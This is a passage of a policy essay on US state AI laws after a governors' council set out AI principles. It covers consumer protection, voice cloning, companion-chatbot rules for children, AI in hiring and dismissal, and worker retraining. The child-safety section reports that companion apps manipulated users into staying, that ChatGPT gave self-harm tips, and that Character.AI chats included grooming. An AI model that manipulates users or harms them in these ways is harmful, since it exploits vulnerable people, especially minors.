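As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years after Polis signed the first law, the act was not yet in force and no Coloradan had used a right under either version. According to Davis Polk, the act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the rules by then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) adds that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could also delay it.

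California's rules, which start on the same day, apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement, as Zweifel-Keegan explains. They do not apply if a loan officer understands the score, weighs it with the other information and has the authority to change the result. Colorado's duties would still apply in that case if the score had materially influenced the refusal. California also exempts most small businesses, whereas Colorado's act covers companies of any size and non-profits. The council says that rules should not keep smaller companies out of the market, and a small lender would probably prefer California's approach on that point.

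### Tennessee's voice-cloning law

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act took effect on 1 July 2024. It amended a 1984 law that gives people the commercial rights to their name and image. The act extends those rights to a person's voice, whether recorded or simulated, as long as listeners can readily identify whose it is. It protects everyone, famous or not, though Governor Bill Lee, a Republican, proposed it so that "no one can steal the voice of Tennessee artists", as quoted in the National Governors Association's *Governors Leading on Artificial Intelligence*.

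Suppose the lender's telephone chatbot copies a well-known country singer's voice without the singer's consent. Under the act, a person who knowingly uses someone's voice without consent to sell a service is liable. The singer could ask a court to stop the lender and to award damages and the profits the lender made from the voice. A record company with an exclusive contract could sue on the singer's behalf. The unauthorised commercial use is also a misdemeanour, with a maximum penalty of just under a year in jail and a fine of $2,500. The company that supplied the software would also be liable if its product's main purpose was to imitate people without permission, but the maker of an ordinary speech program would not be.

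The act gives rights to the person whose voice somebody copied, and protects listeners only by making impersonation riskier. A borrower who took an expensive loan because a singer she admired seemed to recommend it would get nothing under the act and would have to rely on general consumer law.

Other deepfake bans address different harms. Most states have laws against sexual deepfakes, and since May 2025 the federal Take It Down Act has made it a crime to publish intimate images without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones. More than half the states restrict deepfakes in elections. The election laws are harder to defend in court because the Constitution can protect false political speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California ban on deceptive election deepfakes for violating the First Amendment. A ban on using a cloned voice to sell loans is easier to defend because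 the Constitution does not protect misleading advertising.

### The case for relying on general consumer law

Many AI harms are illegal even without AI-specific laws. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and every state has a similar statute that its attorney general can enforce. If a lender's chatbot tells an applicant that a loan has no fees when it does, the lender has deceived her, just as if an employee had said it. Utah's AI act explicitly bars a business from defending itself by pointing out that generative AI made the statement.

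The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law of 1974, also requires lenders to give a refused applicant the specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, another federal law lets her see the report and dispute mistakes in it. Neither law exempts decisions based on a computer model.

Attorneys general from both parties have used such laws against AI companies and companies that use AI. In September 2024 Ken Paxton of Texas, a Republican, used the state's general law on deceptive trade practices to reach a settlement with Pieces Technologies over its claims about the accuracy of software that summarises hospital records. In July 2025 Andrea Campbell of Massachusetts, a Democrat, announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. She alleged that the company had failed to test its lending model for discrimination and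 that the model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Massachusetts had no law like Colorado's, so she relied on existing law.

Bloomberg Law's *Democratic Governors Seek AI Middle Path Policy Under Trump* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the Democratic governors of California, New York, Connecticut and Colorado held that AI rules were not worth the risk to innovation unless lawmakers could show that existing laws fell short. "The idea you got to do something never impresses me," said Ned Lamont of Connecticut, who wanted to know exactly what legislators proposed to do. Governor Polis of Colorado had already signed his state's first AI law by then.

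The White House has since made a similar distinction in arguing for preemption. According to the Daily Herald, a newspaper in suburban Chicago, its March 2026 framework asks Congress to override state AI laws that it considers burdensome but let states enforce general laws that "prevent fraud, and protect consumers". A spokesperson for Newsom replied that the plan would gut California laws in an area that was "a core state responsibility".

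The attorneys general would have to make do with general law, and many of them do not think it is enough. In November 2025, 36 of them wrote to Congress, in a letter announced in the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*. They cited AI-driven scams and deception and defended the laws that states had passed in response. They argued that a technology that changes this quickly needs regulators who can respond quickly, and that states can do so better than Congress. The attorneys general have an interest in keeping their own powers, but they also handle the complaints, so they are well placed to know where the old statutes fail.

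General law usually comes into play after someone has noticed a harm. A loan applicant may not know that a model scored her, so she has little reason to suspect the model or complain about it. The notice required by Colorado's act would tell her. If the model used the wrong income, her federal right to dispute a credit report might not cover the error, because credit reports do not usually list income. Under Colorado's act she could have the figure corrected wherever it came from.

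Lending is a hard case for supporters of special AI laws, since federal law already gives borrowers more protection than most consumers get. A student whom a college rejects based on a model's output has no general federal right to an explanation, so Colorado's act would add more for students than for borrowers. The value of a new ban on voice cloning depends on who needs the protection. Copying a grandson's voice to ask his grandmother for bail money is already fraud under laws much older than AI, so a ban would add little for her. Utah's disclosure rule is more useful than it looks. A lender that lets a customer assume she is talking to a person has not clearly lied to her, so without the rule a court would have to decide whether the lender's silence was deceptive.

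## Protection of children

In the press release, Moore mentions "our kids" alongside workers and consumers. Charles reproduces a post on X saying the council wants states to keep their authority to protect children once companies deploy AI. The published accounts mention no specific measure, such as an age limit for chatbots or a duty to warn parents.

Cox was more specific at a Politico event in Washington in February 2026. Nextgov's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* reports that he supported the Trump administration's push for American AI. He said that developing a model to compete with China was one thing, but "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state", he would get involved and the Supreme Court would back him. Nine months later the council proposed a similar division between development and use. That line is hard to draw for children, because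 whether a chatbot will flirt with a 14-year-old depends largely on decisions its developer made before she opened it.

### Evidence of harm

Most of the new state laws on children and AI deal with companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a personal relationship with the user. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025 and found that 72 per cent had tried an AI companion and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. A survey of this kind does not measure how the products affect the teenagers who use them.

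Legislators have mostly responded to individual deaths. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports on Juliana, a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. These cases show how grave the harm may be, but not how often chatbots contribute to a suicide or whether a particular child would have lived without using them.

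Researchers have also tested the products directly. In 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, repeatedly gave ChatGPT 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53 per cent of the 1,200 responses harmful. The same year, adults working for two child-safety groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, spent 50 hours on Character.AI, a companion service, using accounts registered to children. They logged 669 harmful interactions and classed 296 of them as grooming or sexual exploitation. Campaigners designed both tests to look for failures, so neither figure measures how often ordinary children receive such replies. The products have also changed since the tests, and Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in November 2025. Still, the safeguards of 2025 failed often, including those of ChatGPT, which was not sold as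 a companion.

The evidence that companies design these products to hold a user's attention comes mainly from adults. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps in 2025. The apps answered more than a third of them with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In their experiments with 3,300 adults, such messages kept people chatting longer. Fourteen-year-olds seem unlikely to resist them better, but the study did not test that.

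AI-generated sexual images of minors are a separate problem because the child in the picture may never have used the software. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, confirmed 1,286 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2025, up from two in the first half of 2024. Better searching could hardly explain an increase of that size, though the charity counts only the videos its analysts find. Early in 2026, a bipartisan group of attorneys general demanded that xAI stop its chatbot Grok from generating sexual images of children, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Effort Urging Congress* (2026).

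### California's SB 243

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video-game characters limited to the game, and simple voice assistants. It places duties on the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to users in California.

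Some of these duties apply whatever the user's age:

- If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly state that it is artificial.
- The operator must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish the details. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator has to refer them to a hotline or text line. Without a protocol, it may not run the chatbot at all.
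- The operator must warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

When the operator knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI and, during long conversations, repeat this at least every three hours with a reminder to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the child to engage in sexual conduct. This wording may still allow a chatbot to play the part of a 14-year-old's lover in text if it does neither of these things, though this is surely part of what Cox meant by a sexualised chatbot.

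A person injured by a violation of the law can sue for a court order, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law does not define what counts as a single violation, so if a company failed to send a boy forty break reminders and he could prove that this injured him, it might owe him $1,000 or $40,000. Users have no such right to sue under the Utah and Colorado laws on AI and consumers.

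From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The figure will be hard to interpret because a low number could mean either that few users were in distress or that the software missed most of those who were.

### Adam's Law and Georgia's law

California has already rewritten the part of SB 243 about minors. On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, which had passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors with much heavier ones, most of which start on 1 July 2027. The section that deletes the old duties sets no later date for the deletion, so they appear to lapse on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the new ones begin.

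The new law limits a child's chats to one hour per session and two hours a day. The chatbot does not carry memories between conversations or send push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have feelings, flattering excessively, or discouraging the child from taking breaks or confiding in an adult. Several of these provisions target the sort of behaviour De Freitas found.

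When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the text requires the operator either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. The operator need not notify a parent if doing so could put the child in serious danger. This is somewhat looser than Lecher's account, which says operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

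Operators must also assess the risks to children before they release a new chatbot or substantially change an existing one, and submit to independent audits. Because these duties take effect before any child has used the product, they come close to regulating development, which the council would leave to the federal government when the risks are national. A state could reply that it is regulating a finished product sold to its residents, as it might regulate a car seat.

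Republican-led states have passed companion-chatbot laws too. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) includes Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska among the twelve. Georgia's law takes effect in 2027. Like SB 243, it requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to refer users in crisis to help, but it also requires a procedure for escalating repeated or severe cases. For minors, it goes beyond SB 243 by restricting tactics that prolong use or foster emotional dependence and by requiring tools for parents. Unlike SB 243, it also requires operators to use commercially reasonable methods to estimate a user's age, though only in proportion to the risk that a child will reach features that may generate sexually explicit content.

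On these points, Georgia's law is stricter than the earlier California law, and Adam's Law is stricter than both. The two parties seem to disagree much less about chatbots and children than about AI regulation in general, which helps explain why Cox chose this example.

### A homework assistant that becomes a companion

Suppose a 14-year-old girl uses a general-purpose AI assistant for algebra. After a few weeks, she is talking to it every night about a friend who has dropped her. The assistant keeps a memory of earlier conversations and asks how things went at school. The company's advertisements show people writing reports, and it did not sell her the assistant as a companion.

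SB 243 probably covers the assistant. Its definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and this one can plainly sustain a relationship. The exclusion for productivity tools applies only to bots used for nothing else. Before Newsom signed the bill, Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that it could reach a chatbot with a mainly business purpose if people could also use it for company. The Future of Privacy Forum is less certain in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, and expects doubt about general-purpose products to continue. Adam's Law keeps the same definition. Since legislators named it after a boy who had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI supported it, the broader reading now seems better. The laws in Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are less ambiguous because, as Tobey and colleagues explain, they cover any bot that simulates human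 conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses.

Companies have a strong interest in these definitions. McQue reports that technology companies, including Google, have tried to shape state chatbot laws to exempt some of their key products. An exemption for general-purpose assistants would leave the girl unprotected by these laws, even though her conversations would be the same as on a companion app.

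Even if the law covers the assistant, the company may not know that she is a child. Suppose she gave a false birth date when she signed up, so her account lists her as 19. SB 243 would still require the company to refer her to a crisis line if she wrote about hurting herself, because that duty covers all users. It would not require the company to give her the break reminders or the sexual-content safeguards unless the company *knew* she was a minor. Her messages mention ninth grade and her mother's rule about phones at dinner, but SB 243 gives the company a reason not to look for such clues, because a company that never looks can say it did not know.

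Most of the other states also apply their rules for minors when a company has reason to know a user's age, and the girl's ninth-grade messages might be reason enough. In Georgia, the company would probably have little duty to estimate her age if its assistant blocked sexual content for everyone. Adam's Law requires the operator either to determine users' ages or to give everyone the protections for children. Under those protections, the assistant would no longer remember the girl's troubles, and after two hours she would be unable to use it until the next day.

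A time limit might push a lonely teenager to call a friend or talk to her mother. It might also cut her off at eleven at night when she has nobody else to talk to. Under Adam's Law, a parent can extend the limits, but only if the parent's account is linked to hers. California has set these limits before anyone has good evidence on whether they help lonely teenagers more than they hurt them.

### Age checks, privacy and free speech

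A company cannot identify the children among its users without checking the adults as well. It can ask for a birth date, but a child can make one up. It can estimate age from a face or writing style, which produces errors, or it can demand an identity document, which works better but creates a record that thieves may steal. If a service with 10 million adult users wrongly classed 5 per cent of them as children, half a million people would have to prove their age or accept a child's version. Someone who wants to ask a chatbot about an illness or an abusive husband may decide not to ask if they must upload a passport first.

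California tries to limit the personal data that age checks reveal. Under a separate law passed in 2025, the phone's operating system or app store sends the chatbot company only an age bracket, based on the age entered when the account was set up, so the company never sees an identity document. This makes the check less accurate, since a child with a parent's old phone may count as an adult. New York chose stronger checks in a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2026 and that takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that the law bans twelve categories of unsafe chatbot features for minors and requires providers to use several methods of checking age, at least one of which must not rely on government identification. Providers must delete the age data afterwards.

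The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cited children's free-speech rights in opposing another of the bills Newsom signed on 10 September, which bars social media companies from offering "addictive" features such as infinite scroll to under-16s. Lecher reports that the group said the definition was so broad that the bill would effectively ban under-16s from social media and cut young people off from information they need. This objection applies less to a chatbot law that lets children keep using the product under limits. But if operators find the duties too costly, they may exclude everyone under 18, which would have a similar effect.

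Cox had some grounds for expecting the Supreme Court to back him. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. The majority held that states may keep such material from minors and that the burden on adults was incidental. A state that required age checks for a chatbot offering explicit role-play could rely on that ruling. It gives much less support to age checks for an assistant that mostly helps with algebra, because minors have a constitutional right to read and discuss most of what the assistant produces.

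Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. A mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, declining at that early stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

### The attorneys general and Congress

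Federal proposals to preempt state AI laws often make an exception for child safety, because few members of Congress want to vote against child safety. These exceptions may be narrower than they appear. According to the National Governors Association's summary, the White House framework of March 2026 would preserve state laws "of general applicability" that protect children. A ban on all child sexual abuse images, whether or not they are made with AI, would fit that description. SB 243 applies only to AI products, so it might not qualify.

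Jeter (2026) reports in *45 State and Territory Attorneys General Press Congress to Protect Kids Online* that on 4 November 2026 the National Association of Attorneys General announced a letter to congressional leaders in which 45 attorneys general asked Congress to pass the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act. The bill would set minimum safety standards for social media and gaming platforms and leave states free to enact and enforce their own protections. The attorneys general of Maryland, Indiana and Utah signed the letter, but North Carolina's did not.

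The letter followed a $17 billion settlement between a group of states and Meta, which requires the company to limit minors' daily and night-time use of Facebook and Instagram. According to the Illinois Attorney General, the signatories argued that the bill would place a lasting duty of care on every platform, whereas a settlement binds one company for a limited term. The governors' Principles of Federalism also favour a national minimum that states can exceed. But the letter describes a bill about social media and games, and a general-purpose assistant is neither, so the girl using one for algebra homework would probably still depend on her state for protection.

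## Protection and help for workers

Stanciuc describes the worker principle as a call for "help for workers facing disruption". Moore goes further in the press release and commits governors to "making sure that workers have a voice in deployment of new technology". The X post that Charles reproduces lists workers and children among the people states should remain free to protect.

These are different promises. Suppose an insurance company in Illinois buys software that handles routine claims and decides it now needs only 28 of its 40 claims handlers. If a second program picks the 12 who must leave, they will want protection against an unfair choice. All 40 might have wanted a say earlier, when the company was deciding which claims to hand over to the software. The 12 will also need money and perhaps training, because they would lose their jobs even if the program chose fairly.

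### Illinois's law on automated decisions

*Illinois Public Act 103-0804* applies when employers use a program to make decisions about hiring, promotion, selection for training, discipline, dismissal or the terms of a job. It amended the state's Human Rights Act, its main law against discrimination, and took effect on 1 January 2026.

The definition of AI is broad. It covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or recommendations (quoted in Gage, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law*). A program that has learned from old personnel files how to rank the forty handlers fits easily. A spreadsheet that sorts them by starting date probably does not, because a person chose the rule.

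An employer may not use AI that has the *effect* of discriminating against workers on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. Suppose the program ranks the handlers by how many claims they closed over the past two years. Those who took maternity leave closed fewer, so ten of the twelve lowest-ranked handlers are women, though women are only half the staff. Nobody intended this, but a woman who lost her job would not have to prove intent. The act also forbids employers to use zip codes as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, since an address in a segregated city can indicate a person's race.

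Federal law allows similar claims based on results, but in April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give them low priority. Workers can still sue on their own, but such cases take years. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who says screening software helped to reject him for more than a hundred jobs is suing the software's maker. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let him seek out other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age-discrimination claim. A state agency that still investigates these complaints is more useful to workers now than when Illinois passed the law in 2024.

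The employer must also give notice that it uses AI for these decisions, and failing to do so is itself a violation. The act leaves the content of the notice to the Illinois Department of Human Rights, which proposed rules on 15 May 2026. The proposed rules would have required employers to explain how they used the technology and what kinds of data went into a decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The handlers would then have learned that their claim counts mattered, which they need to know to suspect a problem with maternity leave.

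Within a month the department had temporarily withdrawn the proposal and cancelled a hearing planned for 10 June. Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) points out that the duty to give notice remained in force, but that it was unclear what would count as compliant notice. A cautious employer could follow the withdrawn draft, while others could state in the staff handbook that they may use AI in personnel decisions and do no more unless someone objected.

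A worker can enforce the act by filing a charge with the state's human rights authorities or by suing in state court, according to SHRM's *Illinois Amends the Human Rights Act*. Colorado's law, which also covers employment, gives workers no right to sue. But Illinois doesn't give workers Colorado's rights to an explanation and to corrected data, so the handler may never see the ranking she sues over unless a court orders the company to produce it. The two laws together would protect workers much better than either does alone.

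Neither law stops the company from counting every claim, keystroke and pause. Moore's framework for Maryland, which he set out in September, aims to shield workers from surveillance, according to *Wes Moore links Washington's AI inaction to corruption and dark money* (Curi, 2026). A limit on monitoring would address the problem earlier, because a program cannot rank people on data the employer never collected.

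### A say in how employers introduce AI

The clearest example of workers having a voice is a union agreement rather than a statute. In March 2025, Pennsylvania's Office of Administration signed a binding side letter, an addition to an existing union contract, with SEIU Local 668, which represents nearly 10,000 state employees. The letter set up a permanent group in which union and management discuss generative AI, and it prohibits the use of AI in disciplinary decisions (Sofi, 2026, *State AI Rollouts Are Outrunning Their Own Governance*).

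The union had some influence because the side letter came before the state expanded its use of ChatGPT. Governor Josh Shapiro created a board to govern the state's use of generative AI in September 2023. The side letter followed eighteen months later, and the state expanded ChatGPT to 3,000 employees in 35 agencies only in April 2026. In New York, the commission on protecting workers from displacement by AI will be advising on a decision the state has already made. Nineteen days after launching the commission, Governor Hochul announced that an AI assistant would go from a pilot with 1,200 employees to the whole state workforce of more than 100,000.

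Some states have put weaker versions into law or executive orders. New York's LOADinG Act, which Hochul signed in December 2024, bars automated decision systems in state agencies from overriding rights in existing union contracts. This protects what unions have already won but gives them no say when an agency chooses a system. In California, Newsom's order of September 2023 directed agencies to consult state workers or their representatives about how to assess the effect of generative AI on the state workforce. Agencies don't have to follow the advice they receive, whereas Pennsylvania is bound by a contract.

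All these examples concern state employees because federal law limits states' power over bargaining in private companies. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 governs bargaining between private employers and unions, and courts have long held that it displaces most state laws on the subject. The act excludes state and local employees, so states write the bargaining rules for them. Illinois could therefore give a union of state clerks the right to negotiate over AI, but it could not do the same for the insurance company's claims handlers.

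If the handlers have a union, federal law generally requires the company to bargain over the effects of the layoffs, such as severance pay and transfers. But only about 6 per cent of private-sector employees belonged to a union in 2024. For the rest, a governor can probably offer at most advance notice, a place on an advisory board or a rule against punishing people who complain. Moore's promise describes well what Pennsylvania did as an employer, but governors have much less power to keep it for private-sector workers. The council's plan, as reported, does not ask Congress to change that.

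### How AI has affected jobs so far

How much help workers will need depends on how many lose work, and the evidence on that is mixed. At a roundtable of the National Governors Association (NGA) working group on AI and jobs, the consulting firm McKinsey & Company presented an estimate that more than half of all US work hours could theoretically be automated with existing technology. The NGA's *AI and the Future of Work Roundtable* also reports that the firm expects AI to change the tasks within almost every occupation rather than eliminate jobs on a large scale.

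The estimate measures what the technology could do, so it is a poor guide to layoffs. If software can do half of each claims handler's work, the insurer might dismiss twenty of its forty handlers, or it might keep them all and settle claims faster or take on more customers. McKinsey also sells advice to companies that adopt AI, which is a reason for some caution about both the estimate's size and the reassurance that follows it.

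Employment records provide better evidence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford, used payroll data on millions of American workers to compare occupations that AI can affect heavily, such as software development and customer service, with less exposed ones. After allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, it found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to the least exposed. It found no such decline among older workers in the same occupations.

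In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no measurable effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 1 per cent. The results may not hold in the United States, however, and an average across people who already have jobs can hide trouble for those looking for their first.

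*Labor market impacts of AI*, a March 2026 study by Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, is consistent with both findings. It combined records of how people use Claude with the US government's monthly household survey. Unemployment had not risen systematically since late 2022 among workers in the most exposed occupations, but young people were starting jobs in those occupations at a rate about 14 per cent lower than before, a barely statistically significant difference. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the subject, though it is unclear which result would benefit it.

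So far, AI seems to have made some jobs harder for beginners to get without putting large numbers of experienced people out of work. I would not rely on that pattern for long-range planning, since all these data predate the AI agents of late 2026, which can do far more on their own. But it does suggest that states may be preparing to help the wrong people. Unemployment insurance and most retraining schemes serve workers like the dismissed claims handler. A graduate who was never hired as a claims handler has lost no job and usually hasn't earned enough to qualify for benefits.

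### The roadmap, RAISE US and state training programmes

The NGA set up its Working Group on AI & the Future of Work in January 2026 with McKinsey and the non-profit Center for Civic Futures. Advisors to governors in more than 20 states have met every two months, according to the NGA's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). The group's main product is to be a roadmap for governors, which the NGA promised to release in November 2026. The NGA's *NGA Launches Working Group on AI & the Future of Work* listed four parts of the roadmap: an account of the technology and its likely effects, a survey of state and federal policy, policy options, and ideas for using AI within state government.

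On 5 December the National Governors Association's *Workforce Development & Economic Policy* page carried the announcement of the AI principles but did not list the roadmap among its publications. The partners had earlier planned to unveil the roadmap at a meeting in December, so it may be a few weeks late. The worker principle does not yet have a published programme to support it.

The working group's discussions give some idea of what the roadmap could contain. States described dashboards that track which occupations are exposed to AI, scholarships for short courses, and curricula that colleges design with employers. The advisors also asked whether unemployment trust funds, the reserves from which states pay benefits, are the right way to support displaced workers. In North Carolina, Stein's state, benefits run out after 12 weeks when unemployment is low, so a laid-off handler who started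 a term-long college course the day she lost her job would use up her benefits before finishing it.

The NGA's other project is a $1 million partnership with RAISE US, an organisation led by Gina Raimondo, a Democratic former commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, Braun's Republican predecessor as governor of Indiana. RAISE US already works with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah on apprenticeships, short credentials and incentives for employers to retrain workers and move them to new jobs. The partnership will look for models that other states can copy and will present its findings at the NGA's winter meeting on 18–20 February 2027, according to the National Governors Association's *NGA, RAISE US Announce $1 Million Partnership*. The money pays for policy development and works out to about $18,000 for each of the NGA's 55 members.

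The training happens in state programmes that are older than the current wave of AI. Maryland's EARN programme, which began under a 2013 law, gives grants to groups of employers in one industry, who agree on the skills they lack and train people in them. Indiana's Next Level Jobs, which Holcomb launched in 2017, paid for certificates in fields with many vacancies. It also repaid employers up to $5,000 for each worker they trained and then kept for six months.

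At Indiana's cap of $5,000 per worker, $1 million would retrain 200 people. If AI displaced 1 per cent of the state's labour force of about 3.4 million, retraining them all would cost about $170 million, not including their living expenses during training. The employment data do not show displacement on that scale, so it would be premature to appropriate the money now. But a state could decide in advance what would trigger more spending, such as a given rise in unemployment in exposed occupations, instead of waiting until after layoffs to draft a bill.

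Whether the training works matters as much as its budget. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of programmes that, like Maryland's, train people for a particular industry, and reported earnings gains of 12 to 34 per cent. Those programmes screened applicants carefully and served low-wage workers, so a better-paid claims handler of fifty might gain less. Under employer grants such as Indiana's, a company can collect money for training it would have paid for anyway.

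Training programs also have to choose which jobs to prepare people for, which is a problem. In June 2026 the NGA and Harvard's Project on Workforce released a study of state-funded training in five states, which the National Governors Association (2026) described as a report on how such initiatives fill labour shortages. Training people for vacant jobs as nurses or electricians makes sense while the vacancies last. If AI reduces the number of jobs in many fields at once, better training will mostly change who gets the jobs that remain.

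Income support would then need funding, and neither level of government has much money to spare. This problem seems to be part of the reason for another NGA project, with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank. Peck (2026) writes in *New American Opportunity Project to Address Debt, AI-Driven Economic Disruption* that current and former governors will work with others on how the country can invest in its future and pay for it, and will promote their ideas before the 2028 election.

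### Federal money and its conditions

Preemption displaces state laws, but training programmes consist mostly of spending. If Congress barred states from regulating AI, Indiana could still pay employers to train people, because the payments don't impose rules on anyone. However, the federal government can do a lot of damage to such programmes through the funding it provides.

Much state job training depends on the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, under which Congress gave states nearly $3 billion in 2024. Congress can cut this funding in any year. In its budget proposal for 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to merge this and other training programs into a single grant and spend about $1.6 billion less.

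Federal law also sets standards for job-training courses. Since July 2026 low-income students have been able to use federal Pell grants for training that lasts as little as eight weeks. Governors approve the courses, which must lead to work that is high-wage, high-skill and in demand, and the National Governors Association's *Winter 2026 Workforce Development Policy Institute* advised states to define those terms carefully. Federal law also requires that at least 70 per cent of the people who complete a course find jobs. If AI cut hiring in an occupation, courses for it could fall below that threshold just as more people needed retraining. The courses could then lose their federal money without any official acting against the state.

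A president can also use grants to press a state not to enforce a law, without a vote in Congress. Besides threatening broadband funds, Trump's order of December 2025 told federal agencies to consider conditions on their discretionary grants, those whose recipients officials choose. Suppose the Labor Department offered Illinois $5 million for apprenticeships if the state agreed not to enforce its law on AI in employment while it had the money. If Illinois accepted, the claims handlers would lose the state's help against a biased ranking. Refusing would mean the loss of about 1,000 training places, at Indiana's rate of $5,000 each.

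Illinois could go to court. The Supreme Court has held that Congress must state the conditions on a grant clearly, and that they must relate to the purpose of the spending and not be coercive. An agency that invents a condition on its own has an even weaker legal case, particularly when Congress distributes the money by formula, as it does with most of the training funds. But a college that has to hire instructors for September cannot wait for a ruling the following spring. North Carolina and Vermont have already had this problem with delay in their dispute over disaster aid.

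States can reduce the risk by paying for training themselves. The National Governors Association's *Putting State Dollars to Work* (2026) calls state investment a "flexible and powerful tool", and one advantage is that no federal agency can attach terms to it. However, most states must balance their budgets every year, and a wave of layoffs would cut their tax revenue just as more workers needed training.

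## How the governors want AI rules to be made

Four of the council's six principles concern how governments should write AI rules. Under these principles, lawmakers should both advance innovation and protect the public, base safeguards on credible evidence and review them regularly, keep federal and state rules from duplicating or contradicting each other, and leave room for small companies to compete. Hardly anyone would argue for the opposite, so these principles matter only if they would change a decision about a bill.

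### The public-trust argument

The council's principles make public trust a condition of winning the competition with China, in the warning that Charles quotes. Opponents of AI regulation often treat safeguards as a handicap in that competition. In April, Trooper Sanders, who runs a non-profit that promotes AI safety in the states, had made an argument much like the council's. Sanders (2026) argued in *States are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* that AI will not succeed commercially without public trust, and that the public will withhold its trust until it has assurances of safety and can hold companies to account.

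Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Much of the public distrusts AI.
2. Distrust will slow the spread of AI or the building of it.
3. Safeguards would reduce the distrust.
4. The country would gain more from the added trust than it would lose through the cost of the safeguards.
5. Safeguards therefore help the country compete.

There is good evidence of public distrust. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8 per cent too slowly. More than half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats thought it was too quick. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, put support for more regulation at 66 per cent, up six points since December 2025.

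It is less clear that distrust slows the use of AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman 2026) presents an October survey of 2,980 people by the University of Southern California. In it, 76 per cent of respondents thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 73 per cent of those who use AI every day.

Distrust can hurt AI companies more through voters and officials than through customers. The companies need data centres, and 78 per cent of people in the same survey wanted those regulated more. Sloan reports that Cox and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, have both cracked down on data-centre development. State agencies are also large customers. The StateScoop opinion article *Congress must preserve state authority in AI governance* warns that states may avoid AI tools altogether if they cannot manage the risks. The states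 administer Medicaid, which by Sanders's figures pays for about a fifth of national health spending, so their caution could cost AI companies a lot of business.

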